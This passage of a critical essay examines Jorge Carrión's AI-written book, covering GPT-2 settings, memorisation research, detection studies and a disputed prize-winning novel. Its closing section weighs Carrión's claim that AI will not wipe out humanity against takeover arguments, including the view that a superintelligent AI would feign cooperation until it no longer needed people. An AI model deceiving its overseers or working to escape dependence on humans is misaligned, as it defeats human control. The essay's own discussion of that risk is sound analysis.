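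The penalty of 2.0 is the surprising choice. The rule comes from CTRL, a language model that Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce published in 2019. They also divided the scores of tokens already used, but they found that a value of about 1.2 worked well. In the example, 1.2 would only lower A from 0.71 to 0.55, and it would still be the favourite. (Halving a negative score would improve it, so common software multiplies negative scores instead.)

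The rule also applies to single tokens, including words as common in Spanish as "de" and "la". The program makes both less likely once they have appeared. A penalty this strong pushes the model towards less likely words. Carrión writes in the epilogue that the text is correct but lacks coherence, "or a coherence that we can decipher". Some of that incoherence may come from the value chosen for the penalty. Running the same model again with a penalty of 1.2 would show how much.

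### The word "Visions"

One sentence in the mirror's essay puzzled Carrión. It states that people have begun to perceive artificial intelligences as intelligent beings and "have given us a name: Visions". He couldn't find the origin of the English word in his books.

The book does not make clear how Estampa built the model. They may have fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on some eight million web pages, mostly in English. Or they may have used only its design and trained a new model from scratch on their three sets of Spanish text. If they fine-tuned GPT-2, "Visions" could be left over from its original training.

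Carrión's remark to Marcuzzi about refinement suggests fine-tuning but doesn't identify the base model. Spanish base models were also available. LAIA's *Silvina Ocampo*, made in an Argentine workshop, is a Spanish GPT-2 fine-tuned on Ocampo's stories. Estampa could have used a similar base, but there is no evidence that it did.

The word is weak evidence in any case. Carrión looked for it in his own books, which were only one of the three sets, and Spanish books about technology and popular culture contain a lot of English, such as the name of Marvel's android superhero, Vision. GPT-2 can also assemble a word from fragments even if the whole word never appeared in its training text. A better test would be to give the mirror a long prompt in English. If it continued fluently for a page, it was almost certainly built on a model trained on a great deal of English. If it produced nonsense, a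 Spanish base or training from scratch would be more likely.

### Does the machine copy?

In his introduction, Carrión writes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce text "sin plagiar ni un sintagma de internet" (without plagiarising a single phrase from the internet). Cescut repeats this as a fact about the models, and Rodrigo (2023) also repeats it in *Inteligencia artificial*, but neither tests it.

The claim can't be literally true, since any readable page contains phrases that are already online. Carrión presumably means that the models do not copy recognisable passages, but research had contradicted that before his book appeared. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 itself, checked 1,800 suspicious-looking samples and confirmed that 604 contained passages memorised word for word from the training data, including people's names and phone numbers. Larger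 models can memorise far more. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

These researchers were looking for copies, and ordinary prompts produce far fewer. Carrión's statement is therefore wrong about the models but could still be roughly true of his book. To find out, someone would have to compare its pages with the web and the texts Estampa used. The mirror needs the closest check, because a model trained many times on a small set of books is more likely to reproduce them. Carrión's search for "Visions" in his own work suggests he expected to find sources there.

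Estampa describes such models more carefully than Carrión does. In early 2024 the group trained another one on about 2,300 recordings from the archive of Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture (CCCB), and it wrote an imaginary lecture for eleven hours a day for a month. CCCB's *The Infinite Talk* explains that a model's output "always echoes the training dataset", and that large models imitate the average while small ones are more prone to unlikely combinations. By this account, GPT-2 was the better choice for a writer who wanted surprises, even though GPT-3 was the stronger model.

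### Errors, editing and the closed book

Yagmour Figuera values the book's surprises most. He starts from the American poet Kenneth Goldsmith's idea of "uncreative writing", in which an author selects and rearranges existing text. He argues that a language model does something similar with its training data, so asking whether it is creative in the way that people are supposed to be makes little sense. He is more interested in its stray English and invented facts. These are defects in a source of information, but they can have aesthetic value in a work of art, and they remind readers that the technology is less perfect than the companies suggest.

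The argument works for the four answers about the first AI book, which are funnier than a correct one would have been. It is harder to apply to the whole text, because Carrión decided which errors to keep. Cescut notes that the text doesn't mark his changes, though the epilogue explains how he worked, and compares them with the invisible corrections that editors and translators have always made. Carrión told the Universidad de Ginebra that "they have written and I have edited", adding that he had also set the questions and the criteria. A clumsy sentence in the book may therefore be GPT-3's, Google's or one that he chose to keep. Readers could have judged his editing if the book had included a few pages of raw output beside the edited version.

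One literary scholar tried this kind of collaboration herself, drafting parts of an essay about the book with ChatGPT. She asked it for subtitles, transitions and whole paragraphs in her style. It brought in a work by the Argentine writer Pablo Katchadjian that she had not mentioned, and it got the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler "quite wrong" while sounding confident. She eventually stopped writing with it. Stiegler had warned that people who hand their memory and reasoning to technical systems may lose the ability to think. She applies his warning to company-owned products, and fears that the writer becomes the curator of a corporate text and starts to sound like it.

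Her trial supports only part of this fear. She caught the mistake about Stiegler because she had read him, so the system had not replaced her judgement. A student who had not read him would probably have kept the paragraph. She also found it hard to tell whether the machine had come to write like her or she like the machine. Readers of *Los campos electromagnéticos* do not have this difficulty, because the oddities that Yagmour Figuera admires still make the writing of GPT-2 and GPT-3 recognisable.

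Grande Rosales finds the premises and the procedure more interesting than the resulting text, and Carrión says much the same about *Les Champs magnétiques*. She therefore sees a problem with the book form, because Carrión and Estampa designed two experiments, then edited the results and published them as a book, which hides the process that was supposed to matter. She suggests that readers might work with the material through an application. She also sees a contradiction between Carrión's attacks on "digital imperialism", familiar from *Contra Amazon*, and his fascination with what the technology companies have built.

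Carrión does not hide the contradiction. In the epilogue he urges people to intervene in the system, hack it and distort it. Training a small model on his own books was a modest way of doing so. Prompting Davinci was much less of one, because OpenAI kept control of the model and shut it down in January 2024, less than a year after the book came out.

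## What he says about authorship, work, regulation and danger

### Writing with machines

In the introduction to *Los campos electromagnéticos*, quoted by Grande Rosales, Carrión invites AIs to write "con nosotros o incluso más allá de nosotros" ("with us or even beyond us"). In practice the models wrote and he edited, although he told students at the University of Geneva in December 2023 that he does not like editing.

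Carrión did not expect to use AI for his own writing for the time being. He drafts journalism quickly and enjoys it. Correcting a machine's draft might save him half an hour, but it would make him uncomfortable. He does not mind if others work that way, since some people suffer over every article and many translators already prefer correcting a machine's version to typing out their own. He would also accept help with ideas. If he were writing *Los muertos* now, he said, he could list his characters, ask an AI for more, and develop one of, say, fifteen suggestions himself.

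These reasons come from his temperament, and they don't help another writer decide. The students had asked him a harder question. They quoted the French actor and film-maker Alexandre Astier, who is moved by a work because he knows its maker needed to make it, and asked whether AI could create that intimacy. Carrión answered that the great problem for writers has always been other people, such as publishers, agents and newspaper editors. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the question, because a reader may feel cheated on learning that nobody needed to write a book, even if no writer lost money by it.

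Carrión had also tried GPT-4 on an article about writing and publishing in the age of AI. He wrote his own ten points first, then asked the model for ten ideas, and it came up with seven of his. He concluded that the ideas were already in the air, and therefore in the training data. He compared this to Einstein, who examined patents for precision clocks in Bern while other people were thinking about time as well. According to Carrión, Henri Poincaré had published the relativity of time 20 years earlier. (Poincaré's article dates from 1898, only seven years before Einstein's.)

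The seven matches are weaker evidence than he suggests, because ten editors might also have matched seven points if asked the same question. Nine months earlier he had told Marcuzzi that people keep an advantage in connecting things with no obvious link. His example was a column about whether FC Barcelona had bought referees. He thought an algorithm could have written the first part, but not the shift to his argument that football's crisis is really one of attention, since a match lasts 90 minutes and we can concentrate for only a few seconds. If he is right, the interesting ideas in the later article are the three that GPT-4 missed, which he did not identify to the students.

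He also told them that GPT-4 writes better than 90 per cent of Spaniards. He hoped it might raise the general standard of writing, because people would have to read a draft, correct it and look up the words they did not know before signing it. But someone who writes poorly will struggle to correct a fluent draft, and someone in a hurry will not look anything up.

In 2023 Carrión said that the technology was neither good nor bad by design and that everything depended on its use. He sounded warier by September 2026, when Jiménez reported him as saying that platforms try to keep users interacting and can make them dependent, as infinite scroll did on social networks. Infinite scroll is a design feature, so he seems to have changed his mind about whether design matters. He advised people to learn what a tool does and think about the relationship they want with it before using it. Nothing in that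 interview suggests that he now drafts with AI.

### Can readers tell the difference?

Carrión predicted in the book that GPT-4 or GPT-5 might produce texts indistinguishable from a person's. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the month he presented the book in Buenos Aires. His prediction was cautious, because GPT-3 could already produce short texts of that kind. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites research in which untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's output from human writing, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55 per cent. In six other experiments, with 4,600 participants, people who judged AI-written self-descriptions were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Readers of poetry were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. But people who use language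 models every day for writing can identify AI non-fiction with high accuracy.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a later test, by other researchers, of the idea behind Jorge Carrión Espejo, using much stronger models. Writers with a master's degree in creative writing wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, as did AI models. In one condition, the models received the same instructions as the writers. In the other, the researchers also fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works. Readers compared a human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which, and judged the quality of the writing and its closeness to the author's style. The writers also served as expert readers, but never judged their own excerpts.

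*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which appears to draw on the same experiment, reports that the experts preferred the human excerpt about 83 per cent of the time when the model was only prompted, but preferred the AI excerpt 62 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. Lay readers preferred the AI excerpts. Detection software flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts from the prompted model but only 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned model.

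Carrión predicted part of this. In March 2023 he told Marcuzzi that GPT-4 or its successors would be refined for style, with literary ambition and a poetic tone. He was less accurate about the order, expecting machines to match people first in academic essays, best-sellers, Instagram poetry and self-help, because these genres repeat formulas with small variations. The excerpts, however, imitated critically acclaimed authors. He also thought that refinement matters more than the base model. But GPT-2, refined on his books, wrote an incoherent essay, while newer models refined in much the same way beat trained writers, so the base must matter a great deal.

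Carrión would reply that imitating an existing author is also a formula, and that a 450-word text needs no plot. The researchers write that a whole book still takes human steering and repeated prompting. They did not test the kind of writing he values most, in which an author makes an unexpected connection and has to justify it.

When the expert writers learned that they had preferred AI writing, many began to see the value of writing more in the process and intention behind it and less in the quality of the text. Astier holds this position too, and it is easier to hold if readers can find out how a book was made.

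### A prize-winning novel

A literary prize showed how hard that can be in 2026. The Mexican publisher Almadía gave its new short-novel award, worth €20,000, to *Donde el agua trabaja* ("Where the water works") by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas, about a young woman who leaves her village to work as a seasonal harvester. Cuarto Poder's *Silva Rojas gana premio Almadía* reports that the contest drew 2,204 novels from 22 countries, and that the jury admired the novel's short sentences and masterly silences. The jurors were the novelists Cristina Rivera Garza, Selva Almada and Mónica Ojeda.

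Then *El País* reported that Pangram, an AI detector, classed 99 per cent of the text as machine-written. The launch events stopped, and at the end of October Silva Rojas denied having used AI, according to Diario de Yucatán's *David Silva niega haber usado IA para escribir su novela premiada* (2026). In November Almadía upheld the award after a review involving technologists, lawyers and linguistic experts, which relied on material the author supplied about his writing process. The publisher asked *El País* for an apology but gave no evidence or details, according to La Nación's *El escándalo que mueve la literatura en español*. On 25 November Marco (2026) responded in *Donde la IA trabaja*, concluding from Pangram, the Binoculars index and Tarfe's stylometry (a statistical analysis of style) that AI had written the novel.

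Three tools provide better evidence than one, but they all analyze only the finished text, and they could all misclassify plain, short sentences like those the jury praised. Dated drafts would be better evidence. Almadía may have seen some, but it has not published any, so outsiders cannot check its verdict.

Whichever side is right, the case supports Carrión's prediction. Either AI wrote the novel that three distinguished novelists judged the best of more than two thousand entries, or Silva Rojas wrote it and the software wrongly labelled it as machine-written. Carrión had written in the book that we are already the ones who certify where an image or a piece of information comes from, and that "now we are the machine's assistants". In this case a newspaper used a machine to do the certifying. Almadía objected to giving companies from the global north that authority over Latin American writing,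 a complaint that Carrión, who wrote of GPT-3's "colonial logic", would recognise.

The dispute weakens another of his forecasts, that the market will split into human books and machine books. Such a market needs labels that buyers can trust, and software cannot guarantee them, since the fine-tuned excerpts escaped the detectors. Buyers would also have to care whether a person or a machine wrote a book. In *Know Your Author* (2026), some 250 readers in three groups rated two short stories labelled as human, as AI or not at all. Average ratings were 4.72 for the human label, 4.52 for the AI label and 4.37 for no label, and the differences could easily be chance. However, with so few readers, the study would probably have missed any penalty for the AI label smaller than about 0.6 points.

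The split has better support in visual art. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the pictures they like to human artists, whatever the real source. It also cites evidence that ratings fall when viewers learn of AI authorship after a first impression. But the researchers had no data on purchases, and someone who rates a picture lower may still buy it if it is cheap.

### Jobs, committees and laws

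When Marcuzzi asked whether algorithms would replace writers, Carrión replied that every new technology threatens some professions, eliminates others and creates new ones. He gave the example of a specialist in writing with algorithms, who knows both programming and prose and adapts a model to the texts a company needs. He thought people should use what algorithms lack: vision, concepts, an editorial line and sensory contact with the world.

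He is right about the history, but that is no comfort to the people who lose their jobs, since the new jobs may be fewer and go to someone else. His example has also dated quickly, because a company can now describe the text it wants in ordinary language. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports a median cost of $81 for fine-tuning a model on one author and generating the excerpts. At that price, a publisher has a strong reason to replace a writer even if the machine has no vision of its own.

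By December 2023 Carrión was more worried about employers. He told the Geneva students that the danger of AI lies in which humans control, use or abuse it. He recalled that 70 years earlier publishers avoided paying Spanish writers their royalties if they could, and said that *Sports Illustrated* had published many articles written with ChatGPT to save 100 dollars. He therefore wanted every publisher, museum, newspaper, school and university to have an ethics committee to assess whether a use of AI harms its human employees.

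The magazine's case is less clear than he suggested. The website Futurism had found product reviews in it credited to invented authors with AI-generated portraits. Its publisher replied that an outside contractor had supplied the articles and assured it that people wrote them. A committee inside the magazine would have had to check its suppliers as well as its staff.

The committee would also answer to the managers who hoped to save the money. Carrión's own account of how writers won their rights suggests a stronger remedy. He credits the literary agent Carmen Balcells with demanding a law to protect writers and a ten per cent royalty. A contract that forbids replacing a translator without consent, or a union that can enforce one, would follow her example more closely than a committee, because it would not rely on publishers' goodwill.

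Carrión wants the law to oblige social networks to moderate and curate what they publish, with both algorithms and people. He regards Facebook, Google, TikTok, Instagram and Twitter as media companies, which should have editors like any other. He said that nobody minds when the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* deletes readers' comments, and that Netflix would never show a film of a real rape. He thinks language models made regulation more urgent because they produce statistically likely language without checking whether it is true, and a bot that posts it can pass for a person.

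When he proposed this at a round table, experts in ethics and law thought he was defending censorship. He says they misunderstood him, but their worry is reasonable. Netflix chooses a limited catalogue before anyone sees it, while a social network receives far more posts than any editorial team could read. If the law punishes a network for what it leaves up but not for what it wrongly removes, the network will delete too much. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which already applied to the largest platforms when he spoke, is meant to avoid this. It requires them to assess and reduce serious risks but does not oblige them to monitor everything. Carrión asks for considerably more than that when he compares social networks with Netflix, although some of his examples, such as violent threats, would justify quick removal under almost any system.

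### Hacking the system

Grande Rosales calls *Los campos electromagnéticos* the utopian inversion of *Membrana*. Readers might put her charge of contradiction more bluntly than she does, since Carrión, who wrote *Contra Amazon*, used OpenAI's products to write a book.

His remark about which humans control AI suggests the reply that one can admire a technology and object to its owners, as many people who love cinema dislike the studios. He goes further when he calls for hacking and distorting the system ("hackearlo, distorsionarlo"). On this view, using GPT-3 to write nonsense about avatars is a small act of sabotage, because OpenAI built it for something else.

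That removes the logical contradiction but leaves a practical one. A hack should put the owner at some disadvantage or give the user some control. Odd prompts did neither, and the book gave OpenAI's models publicity in a new language and a place in a literary tradition going back to Breton. The mirror gave him some control, because anyone can download GPT-2 and retrain it without OpenAI's permission. Publishing the mirror for other writers to alter would extend that control to them.

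His picture of an alliance between people and machines also leaves out the companies that control the machines. When Marcuzzi asked whether people and technology could live without one dominating the other, he said yes, because the alternative is dystopia. His examples were slavery, in which people dominate those they consider unworthy, and the stock market, which algorithms dominate. He told her that we are "allies" and "hybrid compounds", and that we already collaborate with the living, the dead and machines. But unlike collaborating with a dead poet, working with a company's machine makes a writer depend on that company, which can change the machine's answers or raise the price.

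### "La IA no nos va a extinguir"

Jiménez's article of September 2026 quotes Carrión in only one full sentence, the headline "AI is not going to wipe us out", and paraphrases the rest of his views. Jiménez writes that Carrión sees a debate among technology magnates such as Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, defenders of regulation, and former insiders who now issue warnings. Carrión wants people to be critical of all these positions. He places reality between utopia and dystopia, currently closer to dystopia.

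Much of his advice is practical. He says people should decide which uses of AI they really need, because it consumes energy and water. He thinks it can help journalists, for example by altering the face of a protected witness. But it can also give plausible answers that are wrong, so he recommends asking for sources, checking them and verifying the result. Checking the sources is essential because a language model can make up a source as easily as a fact. His advice on energy and water is weaker, because one person's restraint hardly affects a data centre. He wanted laws for social networks, and he could ask for laws on AI's use of energy and water too.

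On extinction, Jiménez reports a single argument, that AI systems "todavía" ("still") depend on people to maintain data centres and energy sources. Written out with the steps it needs, it runs as follows:

1. AI systems cannot run without data centres and energy.
2. People maintain both.
3. An AI that exterminated people would therefore stop running.
4. An AI will not do something that stops it running.
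5. So AI will not exterminate us.

The first two premises are true today, and there is serious support for seeing them as an obstacle to extinction. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering in a RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They listed the ability to survive without human maintainers among the capabilities an AI would need to wipe out humanity. They thought extinction would be very hard to bring about, though they could not rule it out. Another Spanish writer, Agustín Fernández Mallo, has a similar view to Carrión's. He says in an interview with Santamarina, *La IA ni nos va a destruir* (2026), that AI will neither destroy us nor solve everything.

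The headline is about the future, but the word "still" limits the second premise to the present. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would need people only until it had machines to do their work, and would have good reason to seem cooperative until then. Their forecast depends on much that nobody has shown, including how soon robots could run a power grid and mine its materials. But Carrión's argument holds only if robots never manage this, which is a stronger claim than theirs on this point. In *Membrana*, he imagined the opposite, with narrators who run a museum after humanity has gone.

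The fourth premise is doubtful even now. It assumes that a dangerous system would value its own survival and foresee the consequences of its actions. A system with no concern for its survival could still help someone make a pathogen, which would keep spreading even if the data centre lost power. Carrión said in 2023 that the danger lies in the humans who control AI, and his argument about power supplies does not address that danger. It also does not cover disasters that kill millions but leave enough technicians alive to keep the machines running.

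Even where AI does depend on people for power, that protects them only if they are willing to cut it off. Hospitals, banks and governments that rely on AI would hesitate to do so, and Carrión himself warned in the same interview that users are becoming dependent on it.
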